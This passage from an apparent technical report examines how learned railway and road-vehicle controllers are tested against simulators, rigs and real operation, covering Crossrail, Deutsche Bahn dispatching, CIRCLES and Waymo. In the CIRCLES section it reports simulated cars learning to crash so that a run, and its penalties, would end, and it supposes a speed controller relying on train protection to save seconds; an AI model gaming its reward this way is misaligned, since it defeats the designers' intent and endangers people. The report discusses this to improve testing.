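| Great Eastern Main Line | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Great Western Main Line | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Platform screen doors | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
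| Tunnel ventilation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Communication management | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total as published | 65 | 12 | 17 | 12 | 106 |

The rows actually add up to 104 tests and 10 "other" results, two fewer than the published totals. Either way, about 60% had passed.

Scholl Sternberg warns that the automation fails a test whenever it meets a situation nobody programmed it for, even if the signalling behaved correctly, and a person then has to work out which of them caused the failure. The weakest large group of results is for the Great Eastern Main Line. The facility used a simulated interlocking for that line, whereas for the Great Western it used a real Siemens interlocking to imitate another manufacturer's. The simulation may have contributed to the Great Eastern's poor results, but the handover between signalling systems could equally have caused them.

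According to Railway Technology (2019), tests at the facility revealed defects and missing functions in that autumn's signalling software, and Crossrail decided to wait for the next version before running trains to a full timetable.

### What Crossrail found only on the track

Running several trains in the tunnels also revealed software problems. London Reconnections' *Crossrail* (2019) reports that the project once expected version 8 of the critical software to be good enough for timetable running. By October 2019 the project had version 10 and hoped version 11 would be good enough.

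A stranger fault was that the platform doors would not close reliably when a train stood at the platform and the tunnel ventilation was running. The ventilation starts automatically when trains queue in the tunnels, and a train can't normally leave until the doors have closed, so the fault would have made any congestion worse. McCrimmon and his co-authors report that both systems met their contracts and had no electrical or mechanical connection, so the link was presumably moving air. The facility had a real door controller but simulated doors, and an engineer working from a diagram of the interfaces would have seen no reason to add air pressure to the model.

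Rail Engineer lists other things that an off-site test can't check, such as whether an installer has wired a motor to the right set of points, whether the radio works everywhere along the line, and whether the digital track map is correct. The map is a particular problem for a learned controller, because if the rig and the controller's training simulator use the same wrong gradient, the controller will pass.

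Testing with more real hardware helps with some of this. Norway's rail infrastructure manager has a laboratory with working points and the motors that move them. But in the presentation *Testing and Commissioning* (2023), Latham, Crossrail's former head of testing, says that some elements can only be tested fully on site.

Siemens has kept using the Crossrail facility since the line opened. Rail Engineer's *Digital practice makes perfect* describes two rigs, one that copies the live railway and one that runs the next planned update, so that engineers can compare them. The same arrangement would suit testing a retrained neural network against the version in service. The article reads like supplier promotion. It credits the facility with a faultless first day, which is fair but incomplete, because the line opened nearly three and a half years late.

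### Dispatching behind an interlocking

When trains run late, dispatchers decide which goes first, where one overtakes another and which track each uses. If a learned agent selects a route that is already occupied, the interlocking blocks it. Engineers can therefore focus tests of the agent on delays and get most of the safety evidence from separate tests of the interlocking.

The interlocking doesn't prevent bad plans. Suppose a single-track line has a passing place with two tracks. The agent sends one eastbound train into each track, then lets a westbound train onto the single track ahead of them. Each move is safe by itself, because each train enters an empty section. But the trains end up in what railway researchers call a deadlock. The eastbound trains can't leave, the westbound train can't get in, and one of them has to reverse.

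Avoiding deadlocks is a large part of the task in Flatland, the simulator that the AI4REALNET project uses. The Swiss, German and French railways sponsored a contest on it, described in *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021). The network is a grid of square cells, each containing one of eight basic track layouts, which can be rotated or mirrored. *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) explains that each test uses a randomly generated network and gives every train a starting position, direction, destination and constant speed. Trains therefore don't need time to accelerate or brake. In real dispatching, that time matters a lot when deciding whether to stop a heavy freight train.

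*Flatland-RL* (2020) reports that Swiss Federal Railways nevertheless adapted several of the best methods from the 2019 contest to its own scheduling data, and that Deutsche Bahn (DB) built its first planning prototypes on Flatland before moving to a more realistic simulator. The paper also says that reinforcement learning needed more research before it could be a solid alternative to conventional optimisation. That research continues in papers such as *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (2026), which applies a partly hierarchical form of reinforcement learning to rescheduling trains.

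DB's more realistic simulator includes actual track layouts, the physical characteristics of trains and the limits set by the signalling. At each step, the agent chooses a speed and the next point setting for every train. The developers tested the agent on a model of the network around Magdeburg, with 29 stations and 343 km of track, in 72 scenarios of 17 to 41 trains. On average, 94% of trains made all their stops and left the area at the right place. The figure was the same when the developers closed a busy track that had stayed open in training. Planning about 42 minutes of traffic took less than 30 seconds.

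In a scenario with 30 trains, a 94% completion rate means that about two fail to complete their journeys, which is too many for a system that runs the line by itself. The system was also compared with a weak baseline, which routed each train separately, with no coordination, and got only 14% to 16% of them through. Comparing it with a conventional optimiser would have been a harder test, as would running it on a second simulator.

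*Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*, a page from DB's rail digitalisation programme, Digitale Schiene Deutschland, describes prototypes that still run in simulation. The programme plans the first operational use on the Stuttgart suburban railway from 2029, but the page is undated and the plan may have changed. Trains there would drive automatically with a driver in the cab.

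### Dispatching tools already in use

Deutsche Bahn already uses AI in dispatching, but only to advise people. Its paper *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) describes two tools. One of them, KI Dispo, is for the train companies' dispatchers, who try to get passengers to their destinations on time. It combines reinforcement learning with a digital twin of the network and shows the dispatcher, who keeps full authority, the effects of a proposed action up to an hour ahead.

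Pitane Blue (2023) reported that a DB dispatching tool, apparently KI Dispo, had avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in a year on suburban lines in Stuttgart, Munich and the Rhine-Main region. Such a figure depends on an estimate of how much delay there would have been without the tool.

A dispatching simulator is likely to be weakest at simulating the effects of an intervention. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) built one for Deutsche Bahn. DLR's *Spurplan-4* explains that trains in the simulation normally follow the order planned in the timetable. After a dispatcher changed something, that order might no longer work, and the simulation occasionally reached an incorrect state. A six-month project in 2022 set out to fix this. An agent trained on a simulator with this fault would get its least reliable feedback on its own actions.

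The other tool, ADA-PMB, helps the dispatchers of DB InfraGO, the company that runs the tracks. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) lists six active areas, with between 500 and 2,200 train journeys a day. The tool takes a snapshot of the traffic and spends up to 60 seconds searching for the plan with the least delay, weighted by the trains' priorities. Dispatchers see the recommendations in a separate window and, if they agree, telephone the signaller. The calls take time, and dispatchers often don't carry out recommendations when many conflicts arise at once, which is when they need the most help.

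Zieger and Richta rejected a purely learned tool because DB InfraGO has a duty not to discriminate between train companies, and it would struggle to explain why a neural network had delayed one company's train in favour of another's. An optimiser can at least prove how close its plan is to the best possible plan. If its best plan has 100 minutes of weighted delay and it can prove that no plan has less than 92, the gap is 8%. ADA-PMB discards any plan with a gap above 10%.

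Machine learning plays a smaller part. A program trained on earlier traffic situations and their solutions predicts trains' speed profiles, which the optimiser uses to guide its search. A bad prediction can slow the search but can't get a plan past the 10% limit, so the learned component doesn't have to be trusted. However, the limit applies only within the optimiser's model, and an optimal plan there can perform poorly on the real line if the model has a train's acceleration wrong.

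In a pilot near Frankfurt, dispatchers followed the suggested train order in 70% of the cases DB analysed, and trains did about 100 seconds better than when dispatchers chose a different order. The comparison wasn't randomised, so dispatchers may have departed from the suggestions mainly in difficult situations, where delays would have been worse anyway.

### Speed control

On the central section of the Elizabeth line, software drives the trains and a separate automatic train protection system supervises it. In simplified form, the protection system calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time:

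v = √(2ad),

where a is the braking rate the train can rely on and d is the distance to the point it must not pass. With a rate of 0.7 m/s² and 500 m to go, the limit is 26.5 m/s, or 95 km/h. If the train goes faster, the protection system applies the brakes.

The same protection could constrain a learned speed controller, much as the interlocking constrains a dispatching agent. The closest current example is DB's traffic management agent, which chooses both speeds and routes but has so far run only in simulation.

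Testers of such a controller would need to count every intervention by the protection system as a failure. Otherwise, training could produce a controller that approaches each station too fast and relies on the protection system to slow the train, because this saves a few seconds. The rig would also need a realistic model of wet and leaf-covered rails, where the braking rate can be much lower than usual.

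### Obstacle detection without a backstop

An interlocking gets its information from devices such as axle counters, which detect trains, so it normally has no information about a person, a fallen tree or a car on the line. Driverless metros largely avoid this problem with tunnels, fences and platform doors, but on an open regional line the driver has to spot obstacles. If a learned detector replaces the driver and misses one, usually nothing else will stop the train.

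The detector also has to decide very early, because a train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide would appear less than three pixels wide to a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 30° view. *Beyond object identification* (2024) adds that recognising a person isn't enough, because people are normally present on platforms and the driver needs to know whether one of them is about to get in the train's way. A human or machine driver usually can't wait to find out, because the train travels another 220 m every five seconds at this speed.

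Braking for every doubtful object would be safer but would make the service unusable, so testers have to measure both missed obstacles and false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than one obstacle in 10,000, they need 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, by the rule of three. A hundred video frames of the same person count as roughly one encounter. Railways have few recordings of people in front of trains, so developers use staged scenes and computer-generated images.

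The German research project safe.trAIn set out to build a safety case for a driverless regional train with AI-based obstacle detection. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), from the project, describes the safety assurance of driverless trains on open track as "still unsolved in general". *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses the project's train as a case study for three concerns: wrong labels in the data, problems with synthetic data, and lack of robustness. The method is to set goals for each concern, turn them into requirements that testers can check, and gather evidence that the detector meets them.

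Detectors are scored against the labels, so if a labeller has overlooked a person in a test image, a detector that misses the same person is still marked correct. Synthetic images have exact labels, but the detector may be responding to how the software draws people. The case study covers selected concerns and is not a finished safety case.

Tests on stored images are open loop, because the detector's output doesn't affect the next image. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) closes the loop for a system that recognises signals. A mathematical model tracks the train and the signals. At each step, the test picks a real photograph that matches the train's location and the signal's state, shows it to the AI and passes the AI's output to the train's control logic. The train then moves forward with a probability of 75%. Otherwise something in its surroundings changes,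 such as a signal. The AI doesn't estimate distances, so the model places every detected object at a fixed distance ahead, and the test can't show whether the AI would recognise a real signal early enough.

The same test can include a monitor, a conventional program that accepts or rejects each detection. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) explores such a monitor for a locomotive that moves around a yard, using AI for perception and conventional software for driving decisions. The monitor can provide strong evidence that a sign reported by the AI is there, but it does not protect against signs the AI has missed. For those, the project has to rely on a thorough description of the surroundings and systematic test cases.

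## How carmakers and robotaxi companies test learned driving systems

A learned driving system converts camera images, and often readings from lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses), into steering and braking commands. Unlike a railway dispatching agent, it has no interlocking to reject a dangerous command. Developers test it using a series of substitutes for driving in real traffic, from recorded drives to real cars in simulated traffic, and can run the same scenario in all of them.

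Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 m ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, the car needs 12.1 m to stop. It covers the other 7.9 m in 0.57 seconds, so the system has that long to detect the pedestrian, decide to brake and build up pressure in the brakes. If this takes 0.5 seconds, the car stops a metre short. If it takes 0.6 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. If the car had already slowed to 30 km/h, the system would have 1.9 seconds to do all this.

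### Replaying recorded drives

The cheapest test feeds the software sensor data from a real drive in which a pedestrian appeared. Testers check how quickly the software detects the pedestrian and whether it then plans to brake. The images contain real glare, blur and shadows, so this is a good test of perception. But the test is open loop, meaning the software's plans don't affect the recorded drive, so small planning errors can't build up. In the closed-loop simulation in *RealEngine* (2025), a planner called ST-P3 produced plans that didn't match from one frame to the next, and the errors added up until the car drove somewhere it shouldn't.

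For closed-loop testing, developers rebuild the recorded street as a three-dimensional model and generate new images from the tested car's position as it moves. In the simplest version, called log replay, all other road users repeat their recorded movements. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses this method because the movements are real and every run is repeatable, but acknowledges that the other road users do not react to the tested car.

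This is a serious weakness when the tested car drives differently from the recorded one, because the tested car can fail for driving more carefully. Suppose the recorded car covered the last 50 m to the van in 3.6 seconds, at 50 km/h, and the pedestrian let it pass before stepping out at 4.5 seconds. The tested car approaches more carefully, at 36 km/h, so at 4.5 seconds it is still 5 m short of the van, and the pedestrian walks out right in front of it. A real pedestrian would probably have waited for this car too. Another car, which followed 20 m behind the recorded one, also keeps to its original 50 km/h and would hit the tested car from behind after about five seconds.

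*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four end-to-end planners, which are neural networks that go directly from sensor data to a planned path. Each of 656 simulated drives ran once with log replay, where other traffic repeats its recorded movements, and once with traffic that reacts. With log replay, 195 drives ended in a collision that was not the planner's fault, compared with 9 when traffic reacted. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car.

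Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139. According to the paper's abstract, log replay under-counts such collisions, but the increase could easily be due to chance. The rule for assigning fault is also crude. A collision counts as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind, so a planner that stops for no reason in moving traffic is not held at fault for the resulting collision.

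Some researchers still prefer log replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its planner among simulated road users that react to it, but tests it on log replay so that errors in the model controlling those road users don't affect the score. This makes sense for comparing two planners, but it is a poor way to estimate how often either would crash.

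### Simulated road users and their errors

The usual remedy is to have a program control each road user. For vehicles, this is often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)))

Here v₀ is the driver's preferred speed and s* is the desired gap, which grows with speed and with Δv. The other parameters are the minimum gap (s₀), the time gap (T), the maximum acceleration (a) and the comfortable braking rate (b). *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) used v₀ = 35 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.24 s, a = 1.3 m/s² and b = 2 m/s² for motorway traffic. At 10 m/s, a car with these values settles about 14.5 m behind the car ahead. If the car ahead suddenly slows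 to 8 m/s, the desired gap rises to 20.6 m and the follower brakes at about 1.4 m/s².

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) does not simulate distracted driving. In its pure mathematical form, it cannot crash into the car ahead, which helps explain why rear-end collisions nearly disappeared when Li and colleagues used it for the vehicles that the tested car obstructed. Real drivers might have had some of those collisions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has checked whether their simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

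The choice of traffic model can affect whether a test drive ends in a collision. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with a few vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), about half the drives changed from collision to no collision or the reverse. Only 5% to 6% changed when the test was repeated without modification. The replacement also reduced the number of vehicles, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from the vehicles' behaviour.

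Pedestrians are harder to model than cars because they can stop, turn back or run. In *AETHER*, a pedestrian at the kerb steps out within the next Δt seconds with probability

1 − exp(−λΔt),

where λ depends on the gap to the approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is giving way, how long the pedestrian has waited and a few other things. If λ is 0.5 per second, the chance of stepping out within a second is 39%. If the car slows down and λ doubles, the chance rises to 63%. (These values are invented.) Li and colleagues fitted most of the model to recorded pedestrians, but the recordings contained too few vehicles giving way, so they had to assume the size of that effect. It is the one that determines how pedestrians respond to a careful car.

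The simulated pedestrians reacted sensibly, stepping out earlier in 92% of the cases where the car gave way. A simple scripted pedestrian, by contrast, walked into the road even when the tested car was on a parallel street. For the van scenario, testers would also have to block the pedestrian's view of the car, because a simulated pedestrian that always has the car's position will tend to wait, and the dangerous case will hardly ever occur.

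Researchers can also train the simulated road users on recorded traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) did this for an existing planning test that had used IDM vehicles, and reported more realistic interactions. But *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that more realistic road users do not always react better. It compared how several learned models reacted when the tested car departed from the recording. All of them had far fewer collisions than log replay. MTR matched recorded driving less closely than CTG, but had fewer collisions and near misses.

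This is likely because the recordings show only how people responded to what the recorded car did. A model can copy the recordings very well and still predict people's reactions poorly when a car brakes unexpectedly beside a van. Testers therefore need to check simulated road users in situations where the tested car misbehaves.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

The generated images can be wrong too. *AETHER* represents a street as many small, coloured, three-dimensional blobs and uses a neural network to repair the images made from them. Li and colleagues ran two planners on real and generated images of the same scenes and scored how well each planner detected objects, with 1 as a perfect score.

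| Planner | Real images | Generated, on the recorded path | Generated, 3 m to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.242 |
| VAD | 0.202 | 0.170 | 0.149 |

The driving model UniAD lost 30% of its score in the simulator while the car was still on the recorded path. It lost more in the other simulators compared, and much more in some. UniAD also detected only 69% of the pedestrians added to the scenes. If it misses one, testers can't easily tell whether the planner or the simulated image is at fault.

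*AETHER* tries to separate the two by marking each moment of a drive as trusted or not. A moment is trusted if the car is within 3 m of the recorded path for UniAD, or 2 m for VAD, and points within 10° of the recorded direction. Of the collisions that were the planner's fault, 64% happened at trusted moments. But the researchers set these distances by comparing generated images with other generated images, so UniAD's initial 30% loss is also present at trusted moments.

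*RECAST* (2026) shows that test results can be sensitive to how a simulator draws the scene. It ran one planner, GTRS-Dense, with the same background and the same movements of another car, and changed only how the simulator drew that car. The planner's results changed, including how well it avoided collisions.

A world model generates the scene itself. It is a neural network, trained on large amounts of video, that predicts what the car's sensors would record next if the car took a given action. In 2025, the London company Wayve described GAIA-2, a world model that generates video from several cameras at once. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar data as well as camera images. One of Waymo's example simulations begins with a real encounter with a car going the wrong way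 and continues with generated data as the robotaxi swerves to avoid it.

A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that older simulators are limited by the data a company has collected on the road, while Waymo's new one can explore situations its cars have never met. Waymo has no recordings of those situations to check the simulator against. It calls the simulations hyper-realistic, but appears not to have published measurements comparing how its driving system behaves in them and on real streets. Li and colleagues, whose own simulator competes with world models, object that such models have no explicit three-dimensional model of the street, so they can invent objects or lose track of them. For example, a pedestrian who walks behind a van might not reappear.

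Testing a learned driving system in a learned world model is riskiest when both were trained on similar data. If a company's recordings contain few children running out between parked vehicles, its driving system may be slow to recognise them. Its world model may also generate children who move more slowly and predictably than real ones, so the driving system may pass the test despite this weakness. A world model also trained on a wide range of other video should share fewer of the driving system's weaknesses, though nobody outside the company can tell how many fewer.

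Testers can check generated images by holding back some real events, regenerating them and comparing the driving system's decisions on both versions. Li and colleagues found that, on recorded paths, plans made from real and generated images differed by an average of 0.41 m for the driving system UniAD and 0.38 m for VAD. Those differences are reasonably small for lane keeping but could matter when a car has little room to pass a van. The check stops working once the car leaves the recorded path, because there is no real image to compare with the generated one.

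### From the test bench to the road

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's own computer receives simulated images through its camera connection. In the van scenario, the system has only 0.07 seconds to spare, so software that needs 0.3 seconds on a developer's workstation but 0.4 on the car's computer would first fail in this test. Testers can also drop a few images just as the pedestrian appears. But the injected images bypass the lens, so the test doesn't cover dirt, low sun or a camera that has shifted in its mount.

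A vehicle-in-the-loop test puts a real car on a closed track and simulates the traffic around it. In *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019), a car at the Mcity track exchanged radio messages with virtual vehicles that responded to its movements. *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022) describes a similar test in South Carolina, with the simulator running on computers inside the car. Both tests used conventional controllers, but the method would be the same for learned ones, and Feng and colleagues used it for their crash-rate tests. In South Carolina, the slope and the weather changed fuel economy by 2% to 3% depending on the direction of travel, so the researchers drove every test both ways and averaged the results.

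Running the van scenario on a track tests real brakes and tyres without endangering anyone. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 m/s², a system that reacts in 0.5 seconds hits the virtual pedestrian at 22 km/h instead of stopping. The same system would have passed in a simulator that assumed dry-road braking. But if the virtual pedestrian exists only as a position in the software, the camera records an empty road and the test doesn't cover perception. Testers can cover perception by using a dummy on a moving platform, as the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP does, though a few dummies represent only a small part of the variation in how people look and move.

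In shadow mode, the new software encounters real pedestrians in unscripted situations, but the results can be misleading because a person or an older version is driving. If a human driver who is wary of the van slows to 30 km/h, the new software also gets 1.9 seconds to detect the pedestrian, and is recorded as doing so comfortably. On its own, it might have arrived at 50 km/h and had less time. Testers therefore have to check the speed it was planning before the pedestrian appeared.

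The last stage before driverless service is supervised driving, in which the software drives and a trained person can take over. The software now drives on real streets, where real people react to it. In the van scenario, however, the supervisor can't take over in time, because the 0.57 seconds are over before they notice that the car isn't braking. Companies therefore can't stage such a case in traffic, and it will rarely occur by itself. If the supervisor takes over early, the drive doesn't show what the car would have done. Developers can rerun the moment in simulation, but the result again depends on the simulated pedestrian.

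### The CIRCLES experiment on Interstate 24

The CIRCLES project took learned controllers from a simulator to ordinary traffic on an unusually large scale. In November 2022, its researchers put about 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth stop-and-go waves. These waves form in dense traffic when one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and cars further back come to a halt. A car that keeps a larger gap and a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* explains that the project used several control algorithms. The learned one ran on Nissan Rogues and controlled only their speed.

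*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a driving controller that was trained in a single-lane simulator because a model of the whole motorway would have been slow and hard to calibrate. The first car in the lane replays the speed of a real car recorded on the interstate. During training, the learned controller's car and 24 simulated human drivers follow it. The simulated humans use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), with settings that make traffic waves grow from car to car. Training used random 50-second pieces of just four recordings, chosen for the waves they contain.

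Log replay is much less of a problem here than in the van scenario, because drivers barely react to the car behind them. Leaving out the neighbouring lanes is a bigger problem, because drivers in those lanes can cut into the larger gap. The team added a lane-changing model to test how the controller handled these cut-ins.

The simulator exposed several bad reward designs before anyone drove a car. The first reward consisted only of penalties for fuel use and strong acceleration. The simulated cars learned to crash, presumably because a crash ended the run and therefore the penalties. With the second reward, the cars still crashed and usually used more fuel. The third counted the fuel use of all 25 cars and looked further ahead, which stopped the crashes, but the controlled cars always kept the largest gap allowed. The fourth added a penalty for large gaps. The controller used on the road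 chose settings for the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control, which made it possible to use many more cars.

That also provided the main safeguard. Others were a mixture of software limits and people:

- The factory cruise control continued to manage the distance to the car ahead. The network could choose only its speed and one of its three gap settings.
- The speed setting had to stay between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph.
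- The controller was meant to switch on only in the westbound direction, where the morning jams occur.
- A trained driver sat in every car.

Because of the first safeguard, the experiment provides little evidence about how safely the network would drive without the factory system.

A central server also sent the cars target speeds based on traffic data. The table shows simulated fuel economy for all vehicles when 4% of them had the controller that went on the road. The ranges cover two versions of the server's speed planner, which the team later combined.

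| Simulated traffic | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 mpg | 34.6 mpg |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 mpg | 46.0–49.2 mpg |
| Free-flowing traffic | 36.9 mpg | 36.8 mpg |

In another simulation of congested traffic, based on data from the interstate, fuel economy improved by 9.1%. The predicted benefit ranged from nothing to about 30%, depending on the traffic. The controller consisted of two networks. The one for speeds below 60 mph also saved a lot of fuel in free-flowing traffic, but it did so by slowing traffic by more than a quarter, so a second network took over at higher speeds.

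The road tests exposed faults that the one-lane simulator could not show. The software at first checked that a car was heading west by testing whether its latitude was increasing. When traffic stood still, small GPS errors could make the car appear to have turned round, so the controller could switch off in the jams it was meant to smooth. Most of the faults during the test week were in the systems around the neural network, not in what it had learned. On the first day, when five cars tried the controller, the cruise control responded late and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was stationary. Bad weather cancelled the main run on Tuesday. On Wednesday, with more than 80 cars running the controller, the server was offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday it was slow or didn't respond at all. The team recorded no problems on Friday, when 100 cars took part.

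Measuring the controlled cars' effect on traffic was harder than running them. Along 4.2 miles of road, 276 cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning, but nobody could know how traffic would have moved without the controlled cars, and it varied too much from day to day to compare days. Jang and colleagues instead compared vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car. Closer vehicles varied less in speed and, according to a fuel model, burned less fuel. In slow traffic on Friday, a measure of the spread in speeds and accelerations was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 m behind.

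This fits with smoothing, but there are other possible explanations. Vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly, and the analysis estimates fuel use per second, not per kilometre. A car that slows from 20 m/s to 17 m/s might cut its fuel use from 1 g to 0.9 g per second, but it would then use 53 g per kilometre instead of 50 g. The drivers also returned to base once the jams had cleared, so vehicles far from any controlled car were probably more often in light traffic. Switching the controllers on and off at random times would have given a fairer comparison.

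In *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), Jang and colleagues report a preliminary saving of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. This figure doesn't cover the whole road, so it can't confirm the simulated 9.1%. The controlled cars made up only about 1% of the data recorded over the week, although their share was higher at peak times. It is also unclear how much the learning contributed, because *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), from the same project, presents evidence that a single car with a hand-written controller can smooth traffic waves.

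### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo has a much longer record, 271.3 million miles with no driver in the car. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. Some of its figures bear directly on the van scenario. By June 2026, Waymo had counted 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. For cyclists, the figures are 9 and 65. The reduction is smallest, at 48%, for crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits one of its cars.

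Waymo, which sells the rides, chose the comparison and did the analysis itself. It takes its own crashes from reports that it must file with the federal government. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This correction favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

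The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped.

The main independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the study mentioned earlier from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS researchers reviewed federal crash reports from several robotaxi companies for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo car. The table shows the study's results beside Waymo's.

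| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All cities in each study | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The columns cover different kinds of crash and different periods, so their figures need not match, and Austin had little mileage in the earlier period. The gap in San Francisco is uncomfortably large, though it may partly reflect Waymo's weighting towards busier neighbourhoods, which raises the human crash rate. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an overall reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. Nobody can do this calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

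Before releasing new software, Waymo decides whether it is ready using its own test results and a safety case, and later uses these crash figures to check that process. The figures suggest that the process has worked well so far, although some faults reached the road and led to recalls. They can't show how much the simulator contributed, because the same cars also benefited from detailed maps, supervised driving and a gradual expansion into new areas.

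## Checking the rig against reality

Road records like Waymo's come too late to check a simulator before release, so engineers use paired tests, running the same test on the surrogate and the real plant. They compare the outcomes and the signals recorded during each run, such as speed or voltage over time. If the differences stay within tolerances set beforehand, they can use the surrogate for similar tests. They also have to state which conditions the comparison covered, because it provides little evidence about others.

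The right tolerance depends on the decision the test supports. In the DLR voltage experiment, the mismatch between software and hardware hardly matters for the 10% limit on real networks, but it determined whether the controller had to act to stay within its 0.5% band.

A comparison is also valid only for the simulator version used in it. Freyer and Düser (2023), in *A study on the transformation of virtual validation methods*, point out that different specialists now build the parts of a vehicle simulation, and each knows the limits of only their own part. They recommend storing the exact model and tool versions with the inputs and results.

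### Euro NCAP's procedure

Euro NCAP has used paired tests since January 2026 to check carmakers' simulations of emergency braking and lane keeping. Its *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) sets out the procedure. Each scenario, such as driving towards a stationary car, has a grid of cells that differ in speed and point of impact. The carmaker first compares its simulation with its own track tests in some of the cells. It then simulates the grid and predicts a colour for each cell, from green (best) to red (worst). Euro NCAP picks cells at random, the carmaker supplies its simulated data for them, and a laboratory runs the same tests with the real car.

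Each pair of results has to agree within the limits below. Euro NCAP marks all of them as provisional until it has more data.

| Scenario group | Start of braking | Start of warning | Impact speed | Distance left after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal (same or opposite direction) | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s | 1 m |
| Turning | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1 m/s | No limit |
| Crossing | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s | No limit |

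The first two limits apply to the time left before the collision when the car brakes or warns. In these three groups, the simulated and real deceleration curves must also have a similarity score of at least 0.5. Lane-keeping tests have a single limit of 0.2 m on the distance to the lane edge. At least 75% of the pairs in a group must agree, or Euro NCAP rejects the simulation for that group. The manufacturer may then be able to simulate again.

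Suppose Euro NCAP runs 12 tests in the longitudinal group, three in each of four scenarios. At least nine of the 12 pairs must agree. Eight agree easily, and the table shows the other four pairs. In each of these, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h and brakes at 8 m/s². The braking times are invented, and the outcomes follow from them.

| Pair | Braking starts, simulated | Braking starts, real | Simulated outcome | Real outcome | Agreement |
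|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.20 s before impact | 1.15 s | Stops 4.6 m short | Stops 3.9 m short | Yes |
| 10 | 1.20 s | 1.10 s | Stops 4.6 m short | Stops 3.2 m short | No, distance |
| 11 | 0.87 s | 0.77 s | Stops just short | Hits at 4.7 m/s | No, impact speed |
| 12 | 1.50 s | 1.20 s | Stops 8.8 m short | Stops 4.6 m short | No, braking time and distance |

Nine of the 12 pairs agree, so the simulation narrowly passes. In pair 11, a timing error half the permitted size makes the difference between a stop and a 17 km/h collision. In pair 10, the timing is also within its limit, but the car covers a metre in 0.07 seconds, so the distance limit is much stricter than the timing limit at this speed. Pairs 10 and 12 would have passed a check of collisions alone.

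The 75% rule gives all disagreements equal weight, although the missed collision in pair 11 is worse than an extra metre of clearance. Twelve tests also provide fairly little information about the rest of the grid. A simulation that agreed with reality in only 60% of all cells would still have a 23% chance of passing, compared with 97% for one that agreed in 90%. With nine agreements out of 12, the tester can be 95% confident only that the simulation agrees with reality in more than 47% of all cells. Even 12 out of 12 would raise that figure only to 78%.

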